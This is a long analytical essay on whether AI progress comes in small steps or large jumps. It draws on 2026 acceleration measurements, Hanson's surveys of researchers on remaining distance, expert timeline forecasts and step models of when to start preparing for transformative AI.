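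Anthropic's models in 2026 are an example of lumpy progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that they have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the speedup to AI's help with research and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR had unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The Indian Express quotes the main figures in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

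Others have read the same chart as showing a jump at Claude Mythos. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support that reading, but that the unreleased models in METR's report rule it out. When dprkay refitted the data with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, which is still a large acceleration but less than 1.9.

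*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, offers a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. The industry's speedup in 2024 came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models show no similar change until late 2025. Each company seems to have roughly doubled its pace once, and nostalgebraist suspects that both did so by training reasoning models on a large scale. If so, Anthropic may have sped up because it adopted a known method late, and not mainly because AI was doing research.

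On that reading, the industry's record is smoother than any one company's because it includes only whichever company is ahead at the time. When the leader slows down, another company takes its place in the record.

### The error in prediction

Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

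This series is much lumpier than the ECI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

Even the slow decline was uneven. The Free Press Journal's account of the post, *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but was little better on this measure. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. The rapid fall began with GPT-5.3.

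By some point in 2026, OpenAI had a model at about 0.76. At the earlier rate, getting there from GPT-4 would have taken nearly seven years, but it took about three and a half. The 2026 models were therefore about three years ahead of the old trend, more than twice o1's lead on the ECI.

Some of this may be an artefact of measurement. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that it used a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into pieces, which affects the score. If the figures are sound, a sudden discovery isn't needed to explain them, because OpenAI credits the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

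Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the ECI rose by 27 points while log-perplexity hardly changed. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from work done after pretraining, above all from training models to reason. Pretraining then began to improve again in 2026. Each source of progress was lumpy, but they advanced at different times, and the ECI kept rising throughout.

### When steady gains look sudden

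Around 2022, researchers reported that large language models had "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lacked entirely and which appeared abruptly as models grew. Critics replied that much of the abruptness came from how the tests were scored. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model that gets most of the steps right scores the same as one that gets none right.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose a task has many steps, one mistake ruins it, and an AI's chance of a mistake at each step halves every year.

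| Year | Chance of a mistake at each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 17% | practically zero | 4 steps |
| 2 | 8% | 43% | 0.02% | 8 steps |
| 3 | 4% | 66% | 1.7% | 17 steps |
| 4 | 2% | 82% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 5 | 1% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 6 | 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 138 steps |

Someone who tests only 100-step tasks sees almost no success for three years and then a rapid rise. The last column shows the same progress as METR would measure it, as a steady doubling, and both results are accurate. Similarly, aircraft improved gradually until they could cross the Atlantic.

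Open problems in mathematics are an extreme version of this test. An incomplete proof doesn't settle a conjecture, and the problems are open only because human experts have failed to solve them. An AI could therefore improve steadily for years without solving any famous ones, and then solve many within months. This is roughly what happened in 2026. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before major results began to arrive in quick succession, after an upgrade to the model at about 0.76. In November, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

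The scoring can't explain all of the jump in proofs. It began in a year when log-perplexity was also falling much faster than before, so the models had probably improved quickly as well as crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can say how much of the leap in mathematics came from lower log-perplexity, since nearly everything about the models was improving at once. Partial marks for the failed attempts would help to separate the two explanations, because if the failed proofs had been getting steadily closer to complete, the jump came mostly from the scoring.

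Even a perfectly smooth measure of progress gives little warning of new abilities if nobody knows at what scores they will appear. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step. At scores below about 0.8, OpenAI's models became transformative in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that none of this was obvious beforehand. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. In terms of the earlier model, an observer can count the steps accurately without knowing where the threshold is.

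### Where the efficiency gains came from

To find out whether ideas arrive in lumps, researchers try to separate gains due to better methods from gains due to more computing power. They can't observe progress in methods directly, so they usually estimate it as the improvement left over after accounting for computing power.

Older evidence suggests that AI progressed in small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 review by Grace that covered chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. The improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. Grace thought the estimates of speed were probably too high, because people are more likely to measure progress on problems where it is fast.

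*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that better algorithms often have the same effect as doubling computing power every one to two years, but some fields stagnate while others improve rapidly.

The usual calculation for language models assumes that a better method multiplies the value of computing power by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes their results as conclusive evidence against it, because past improvements have helped large training runs far more than small ones.

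The transformer is a likely example, since its advantage over earlier recurrent networks grows with scale. A single change of this kind could account for much of the total gain, even if most published improvements were small.

### How growing investment can hide a jump

The ECI and METR's time horizon look fairly smooth apart from the change of pace around 2024, while log-perplexity and the record of solved problems look lumpy. The smooth measures may still conceal large jumps in ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme model that shows how. Let A be the quality of the methods, T the computing power used in training and C the resulting capability. Then

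C = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better methods help only as far as there is enough computing power to exploit them.

Suppose that A and T are both 1, that T quadruples every year, and that someone finds an idea that raises A to 100 overnight. Capability doesn't change that day, because T is still 1. It then grows 16-fold a year instead of fourfold until T reaches 100, about 3.3 years later, when growth returns to fourfold. On a logarithmic chart, the hundredfold rise in A makes the capability line twice as steep for those 3.3 years but causes no jump.

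The break in 2024 looks a little like this, with a small jump and a slope that roughly doubled. But a temporary surge of spending on a new method would look much the same. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the recent pace to such a surge. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, took up a sizable share of computing budgets and its computing use could no longer grow faster than those budgets.

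*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the reverse may also be true, with researchers finding methods that work best at large scale because computing power was growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for and find other kinds of improvement.

Investment also makes the arrival date of AI more predictable while it keeps growing. Suppose that AI needs 16 more doublings of effective computing power. Bigger computers supply a steady one doubling a year. New ideas come at random, about once every four years, and each is worth four doublings. AI then arrives in 8.5 years on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 years. If spending levels off and computers stop growing, all 16 doublings must come from four new ideas. The mean wait rises to 16 years and the standard deviation to eight, even though the size and frequency of ideas haven't changed.

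## How well anyone can judge the remaining distance

Small steps make an early arrival unlikely only if many of them are left, and informed people have disagreed by a factor of ten about how much is left. Hanson's estimate of a wait of centuries goes back to a 2012 conference on probability in AI, which he attended two decades after working in the field. *AI Progress Estimate* describes how he asked people there what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in twenty years, measured from where it stood at the start of that period, rather than asking them for a date.

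Hanson guessed that the areas he knew best had covered 5% to 10% of the distance in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. The remaining distance would then take another 180 years if the figure is 10%, or 380 if it is 5%. Hanson concluded that AI probably had "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries" at that pace.

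He went on collecting answers until 2017. The last column below extends some of them at a constant rate.

| Year | Researcher and field | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
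| 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 10% | 180 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | 180 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

Nobody could measure these shares, yet the choice between 5% and 10% alone moves the date by 200 years.

Hanson told AI Impacts that he trusts this question more than a request for a date because people who think about AI in general rely on simple, abstract theories and overlook messy details. A researcher who has worked on the same problems for twenty years remembers the obstacles that remain. Experience also guards against mistaking one success for general ability, as people did in the 1960s when they thought a machine that could play chess could do anything.

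### If the pace changes

In his arithmetic, Hanson assumes that progress continues at its average speed. The table shows how long the remaining distance takes if the speed has been doubling regularly and keeps doubling.

| Speed of progress | Years left if 20 years covered 5% | Years left if 20 years covered 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 380 | 180 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 68 | 49 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 39 | 30 |
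| Doubles every 5 years | 21 | 16 |

Someone who accepted Hanson's 5% in 2012 could therefore have expected human-level AI around 2392 if the speed of progress was constant, or around 2033 if it was doubling every five years. Researchers would surely notice doubling at that rate, which makes progress 16 times faster after twenty years. Doubling every twenty years is easier to miss, and it still cuts the wait from 380 years to 68. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* also raises the possibility that researchers don't think of steady exponential growth as acceleration.

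Some of the later answers Hanson received did report a change. In 2016, Kautz said that progress in language had noticeably accelerated over the previous five years, and another researcher said the same of robotics. Without that acceleration, Kautz's figure implies that language software would have covered only about 15% of the distance by 2026. That is hard to reconcile with what language models can now do, though robotic grasping may still have a long way to go.

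### Whose experience counts

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolated all the usable answers Hanson had collected at a constant rate and got a median wait of 372 years from 2020. AI Impacts put much the same question to machine learning researchers in 2016, and their answers implied a wait of 36 years. Those researchers' median answer to one direct question about the date was also 36 years from 2020. Asking them about past progress did not make them more pessimistic, although Hanson's account of abstract thinking would suggest that it should.

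How long they had worked in their field mattered more. The 69 people with less than ten years' experience implied a wait of 24 years, and the eight with at least twenty years' experience implied 142. Hanson would trust the eight. But accelerating progress can produce the same pattern even if everyone judges the past correctly, and in that case the more experienced people make worse forecasts. If the speed of progress doubles every five years and human-level AI is about 12 years away, a researcher who assumes a constant rate will expect to wait 40 years if they have five years' experience and 85 if they have twenty.

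The real gap is larger than the one in this example, and eight people are too few to explain it. But a tenfold disagreement between surveys is a problem for Hanson's argument, because in the earlier calculation for AI a century away, even a fivefold error made it impossible to rule out a surprise within five years.

### Asking for a date

Surveys have long asked for a date. In one from 1973, cited by Coefficient Giving (the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy), almost all the computer scientists expected human-level computing to take more than twenty years. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from about the time of Hanson's post. Its respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

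AI Impacts has since run four large surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question covers when machines could fully automate every occupation. In the table, the dates for all tasks and the newest date for all occupations come from Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The two earlier dates for all occupations come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

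| Survey | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait until AI can do all tasks fell from 45 years to 18 in only eight years. The newest figures come from a survey of 1,580 researchers, with a response rate of about 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less. AI Impacts published the answers in September 2026 but collected them before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

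The gap between the columns is harder to explain. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date for occupations to the need for economic deployment. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. In 2019, Hanson cited this inconsistency as a reason to distrust researchers' dates. He thought the waits for the two milestones differed by a factor of about two, but in the newest survey they differ by a factor of four.

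Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a related mistake in 2016 when he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his later explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had pictured radiologists as only interpreting scans. About a hundred approved AI systems now interpret scans, so he was much closer to being right about that task than about the radiologist's whole job.

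The surveys' smooth curves are also weaker evidence about lumpiness than they appear. In 2023, the combined forecast for all tasks gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A single step with a constant chance of about 3% a year gives nearly the same odds. But pooling forecasts from people who disagree about the remaining distance can produce a similar curve, even if each of them expects many small steps.

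The survey forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each person's few answers and then merge the curves, and that both stages involve choices. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### How recent forecasts have fared

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

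| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
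| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Not every forecast was too low. Todd's own estimate of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters rightly expected little effect on total output or employment. The four misses may also come from one mistake, since someone who underestimates how fast AI is improving will be too low on mathematics, programming and revenue at once.

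### Jumps or a faster trend

A wrong forecast of when transformative AI arrives is not, on its own, evidence that progress is lumpy. If the threshold for transformative AI is 100 small steps away and researchers take them twice as fast as expected, it arrives in half the expected time, even though no step is larger than before.

Todd attributes his early misses mainly to misjudging the speed of progress. He made two mistakes, neither of which involved a jump. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also failed to appreciate that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%.

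Mathematics is the most likely exception. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list until about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, but he reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another problem on the list, followed in November.

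The FrontierMath scores also rose faster than a modest change of pace would explain. Todd's forecasts of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030 imply that the odds of solving a problem would rise about 70-fold in four years. The odds rose about 24-fold in the nine months after the end of 2025, roughly four times the forecast rate. All-or-nothing scoring can make part of such a rise look sudden, as with the open problems AI solved in 2026.

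A forecast that assumes steady progress can still be wrong by decades. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power AGI would need and how soon developers would have it. Her median arrival date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that her main assumptions held up well, including that progress would come from steadily growing computing power. Yet her date now looks about twenty years too late.

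Forecasters also revise their estimates of the remaining distance. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. But he also cut the horizon that automated coding would require from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months, without any AI system having to improve.

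### How much work remains in late 2026

AI research now provides a more direct measure of the remaining distance than Hanson had in 2012. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
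| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If the odds of success kept rising at the same rate, both figures would reach 90% in about 16 months, or early 2028. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But two readings are weak evidence of a trend, and research projects last much longer than eight hours.

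Progress is also very uneven. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. They still rarely did high-level planning. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that they struggle with research judgement and that people often have to correct work that looked finished. If full automation needs every part of the job, its date depends on the parts agents do worst. Averages such as 46% can make full automation look closer than it is.

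### Current forecasts

Some of the earliest dates appear in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of the AI Futures Project's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

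The group's forecast dates have moved back and forth. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, focused on 2027. Isshiki, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports that the group's December 2025 model, which took more account of shortages of power, chips and data centres, gave May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. The milestones differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but the swings are large for forecasts of events only a few years away.

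Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people are overreacting, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who fear extreme risks from AI mostly expect them in a few years rather than months. It also quotes a sceptic who objects that METR's redacted report "is missing too much".

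Forecasts of AGI tend to be later. In early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A major source of disagreement is how much AI will speed up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that six years' worth of progress would happen in two, while superforecasters gave 8%.

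People can expect AGI soon without believing that progress comes in small steps. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers. About 22% said AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years, yet 52% said it needs a fundamental breakthrough. If nobody who thinks AGI already exists also thinks it needs a breakthrough, at least 18% of the sample expect both a breakthrough and AGI within five years.

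### A mean wait of five years

A mean wait of five years is within the range of these forecasts. The table shows the step model's results with that mean instead of Hanson's 200 years.

| Equal steps left | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 45% | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 6% | 34% | 59% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 8% | 54% | 99.5% |

The chance of arrival next year is still nearly 4,000 times as high with one step as with ten, but the chance of arrival within three years is only about five times as high. Over five years, the two forecasts nearly agree, and over ten years, arrival is more likely with ten steps. With Hanson's mean of 200 years, by contrast, ten steps made arrival within a decade practically impossible.

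The ten-step figures also assume that the forecaster knows how many steps are left and how long they take on average. Suppose instead that the steps are so small that luck has no effect, but the estimate of five years has a typical error of a factor of two. The chance of arrival is then about 1% within one year and 23% within three. With a typical error of a factor of three, the chances are about 7% and 32%.

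Hanson's case for a low chance of early arrival therefore rests mostly on his estimate of the distance. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI will take 100 small steps and a mean of 200 years, and a 10% chance that it will take ten steps and a mean of five years. The forecaster should then put the chance of arrival within ten years at about 10%. A forecaster who is certain that the mean is 200 years, but expects a single giant step, should put it at only 4.9%.

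## When to prepare if the date is uncertain

Preparing now for transformative AI uses up money and effort that could otherwise grow, and it may address the wrong problem, but waiting risks starting too late. When to start depends on how long preparation takes and whether anyone will see a signal in time to begin, as well as on the odds of each arrival date.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson gave AI Impacts two general reasons to wait. People will know more about the problem later, and if they save their resources, they will have more to spend on it. At a return of 4% a year above inflation, for example, a fund grows sevenfold in fifty years.

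Hanson thinks the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time until people need it, and that starting ten times too early would be "crazy". He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. It would have been silly for them to build a field of research on nuclear conflict. Hanson's *Foom update* (2022) repeats the argument with cars and international courts. Control usually depends on details, so people have usually waited for concrete examples.

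Engineers anticipate some failures that never happen. The designers of a nuclear plant try to work out what would happen if any part, or any pair of parts, failed. But they need a concrete design to do this. Most failures, like car crashes, are small and frequent enough to learn from. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson imagines a taxi firm whose AI scheduler stops sending cars to passengers. The firm would quickly notice and replace the scheduler.

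Early warnings can also lead people to ignore later ones. Enthusiasts have been announcing the age of space colonisation for fifty years, and Hanson expects people to ignore them when it comes. He fears that people will also ignore warnings about AI when it arrives.

Hanson thinks the right amount of effort is "not zero at any time", because some people must always be asking whether it is time to start, and they can't judge that without doing some of the work. He thought a dozen people could be enough, or a hundred if their work also advanced other subjects, such as decision theory. He also suggested that it might be time to set up a tracking system, so that people would know when to begin building the field.

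The year-1000 analogy is persuasive only if AI is far away, since people in 1000 were more than nine centuries from the first nuclear weapon. By Hanson's rule, someone who expects AI in ten years and thinks a research field takes ten years to build should start now, even if AI progresses in small steps. The argument from concrete detail has also weakened since 2019, because researchers now have capable systems to study, though they may still lack the most important details if a new design replaces the current one.

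### When the event gives no warning

Hanson accepts that waiting to prepare fails if AI appears all at once, at a time nobody can predict, and nobody can influence it afterwards, but he thinks this is unlikely. In 2022, he said he was puzzled that many experts reject the sudden-jump scenario and still want to work on AI risk now. These positions are consistent if those experts think the threshold is close and preparation is slow.

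The possibility of a jump without warning doesn't justify spending everything today, though. Suppose that one step remains and takes 200 years on average, so AI has a 0.5% chance of arriving each year. A fund that grows by 4% a year gains more from a year's delay than it loses from the chance that AI arrives first. That chance stays the same every year, so the same reasoning always favors waiting. Someone who followed it would have spent nothing on preparation by the time AI arrived.

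The reasoning fails because it assumes every dollar of preparation is equally useful. Each of the first few researchers on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the thousandth, so it makes sense to pay for some work now and let the rest grow. If the average wait is 20 years instead, the chance of arrival is about 5% a year, and even the simple comparison favours spending now.

Funders can also be wrong about how fast their resources will grow. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that funding linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. If that growth continued, it would be a strong reason to wait, yet the essay concludes that funders should probably spend more now. One of the two funders it names, the FTX Foundation, collapsed in November 2022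 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

### Which work to do first

Some kinds of work lose more value than others when done early. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written in 2014, gives "nearsightedness" as the main reason to delay. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what would help, so a decade of research may address the wrong risk or pursue the wrong solution.

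Ord sets four considerations against this:

- Correcting a mistaken plan saves more the sooner people do it.
- Training and better organisation pay off for longer if they come early.
- Recruiting people or investing money creates more resources for later.
- Some research has many stages that must follow one another, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start.

Ord was least sure about the last of these, and noted that examples from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most. He thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended doing general work first and most of the specific research later.

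This advice assumed a long wait. Ord cited a survey in which human-level AI had even odds of arriving by 2040 or 2050. If recruitment makes a research community grow by 10% a year, one extra researcher today becomes about 17 in thirty years but only 1.6 in five. A five-year wait therefore leaves much less to gain from growth, and it also makes nearsightedness a smaller problem.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that people today have a special responsibility to prepare for AI arriving early. Only people working now can help if it comes in ten years, whereas many others will have had time to work on its risks if it comes in fifty. He divided the future into "soon", the next two decades, and "later", the five decades or so after that.

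His first model assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra unit of work then matters less when others will do more. The value of work aimed at an early arrival, relative to work aimed at a later one, is the product of three ratios:

(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon).

Here p is the probability of arrival in each period, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work people will do before AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the ratios for p, n and r. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work on the early case about three times as valuable as work on the later case. In a second model, where work today attracts more work tomorrow, work on the later case is about one and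 a half times as valuable as work on the early case. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie in between. The estimates came from between five and eight people and varied widely, with those for the r ratio running from 1.4 to 30.

The first of the three ratios depends heavily on lumpiness. The next table keeps the other two medians and uses the step model with a mean wait of 200 years.

| View of progress | AI within 20 years | AI in the following 50 years | Value of work on the early case, relative to the later one |
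|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 9.5% | 20% | 7 times |
| Ten steps | 1 in 9 million | 0.3% | 1/2,000 |
| 10% chance of one step, 90% chance of ten | 0.95% | 2.3% | 6 times |

Someone who is 90% confident that transformative AI requires ten steps should still rank work on the early case nearly as highly as someone who is certain it requires only one. Almost all the chance of arrival within 70 years comes from the one-step view, so that view determines how the chance divides between the earlier and later periods.

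Cotton-Barratt also saw why people might neglect the possibility that AI arrives early. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of coming soon. In most cases where it doesn't, people will look back and think the chance was always close to zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste. Hanson had a similar worry about false alarms, but Cotton-Barratt thought people could guard against the damage from them and wanted more work on the scenario where AI comes soon.

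### Lead times and triggers

The step model can show when preparation has to begin. Suppose preparation takes ten years and the mean wait for AI is 200 years. If AI arrives in a single step, a society that starts preparing today still has a 4.9% chance of not being ready in time. Each year of delay adds roughly half a percentage point, and there will be no warning beforehand, because the first sign of progress is AI's arrival.

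With ten steps, people can wait and count them before starting to prepare. If preparation takes ten years, the chance that the remaining steps finish first is 1.4% when people start after the seventh step, 9% after the eighth, and 39% after the ninth. Preparation therefore has to start well before the last step, while the average remaining wait is still several times as long as the preparation.

If progress comes in larger steps, people need to start preparing earlier. The next table shows the latest point at which they can start and still keep the chance of being late below 5%.

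| Equal steps in total | Latest safe start | Share of the steps done | Average wait left | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Now | 0% | 200 years | 4.9% |
| 2 | Now | 0% | 200 years | 0.5% |
| 5 | After the 3rd | 60% | 80 years | 2.6% |
| 10 | After the 7th | 70% | 60 years | 1.4% |
| 20 | After the 16th | 80% | 40 years | 1.9% |
| 100 | After the 90th | 90% | 20 years | 3.2% |

With two steps, people who wait for the first one have a 9.5% chance of being late. The fourth column also shows that a society that starts at the trigger finishes preparing earlier than necessary by a wider margin when steps are larger. On average, it finishes about 50 years early with ten steps and about ten years early with 100.

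These numbers depend on the ratio between the preparation time and the mean wait. If the mean wait is five years, as some forecasters expect as of late 2026, each of ten steps takes six months on average. A one-year preparation can then wait until the fourth step is complete, with a 1.7% chance of being late. A two-year preparation has to start once the first step is complete. A three-year preparation has an 8% chance of being late even if it starts today, so people who need that long gain nothing by waiting for a trigger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that many preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest credible forecasts. It also advises against waiting for experts to agree, since they may keep disagreeing until events show who was right.

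A trigger also has to be observable. Hanson proposed a tracking system that would involve listing the problems AI can't yet handle and asking experts how close each one is to being solved. He also proposed tracking how automated some 800 kinds of job are. In the twenty years of data he had studied, the factors that predict automation had hardly changed. Such data would show AI's ordinary effects on work, but Hanson acknowledged that they don't measure the chance of an extreme outcome. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* recommends that AI companies watch for signs that AI is speeding up its own development, including the pace of software progress. If progress comes in large steps, that signal comes late, because an observer needs to see several big advances to detect an acceleration.

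### When lumpiness itself is uncertain

Nobody knows how many steps remain, so a planner has to assign probabilities to different numbers of steps. Suppose the planner gives a 10% chance to one step and a 90% chance to ten, with a mean arrival time of 200 years in either case. The chance of arrival within ten years is 4.9% if one step remains and about 2 in 10 billion if ten remain. The overall chance is therefore about 0.49%, almost all of it from the one-step case.

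A forecaster who thinks smooth progress is probable may still want to prepare for a jump. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a general reason. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. When the result is much smaller than the chance of a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic, it is a poor guide to the real risk. Even a forecaster who gives the one-step view only a 1% chance should put the risk over ten years at about 0.05%, more than two million times the ten-step figure.

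A plan that relies entirely on a trigger does not account for this risk. A planner who waits for the seventh step has about an 11% chance of eventually being late. Ten of those percentage points come from the one-step view, in which there is never a seventh step.

Insurance is still worth buying only up to a certain price. Suppose that being unprepared would cause damage with a present value of $10 trillion, that preparation would prevent all of it, and that money grows at 4% a year. Postponing a ten-year programme by a decade leaves people unprepared if AI arrives between year 10 and year 20. On the mixed view, the chance of that is about 0.46%, so the delay has an expected cost of $46 billion. The delay also saves about a third of the programme's cost, because the money grows in the meantime. Starting now is therefore better only if the programme costs less than about $140 billion.

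Nearsightedness can sharply lower that limit. If work done now has only a one in ten chance of being the right work, and people would otherwise have to repeat it in ten years, starting now is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $5 billion. That would pay for a sizable research community but not a reorganisation of the economy. The limit rises in proportion to the damage and to the probability of one step, so people who expect human extinction will accept far higher costs.

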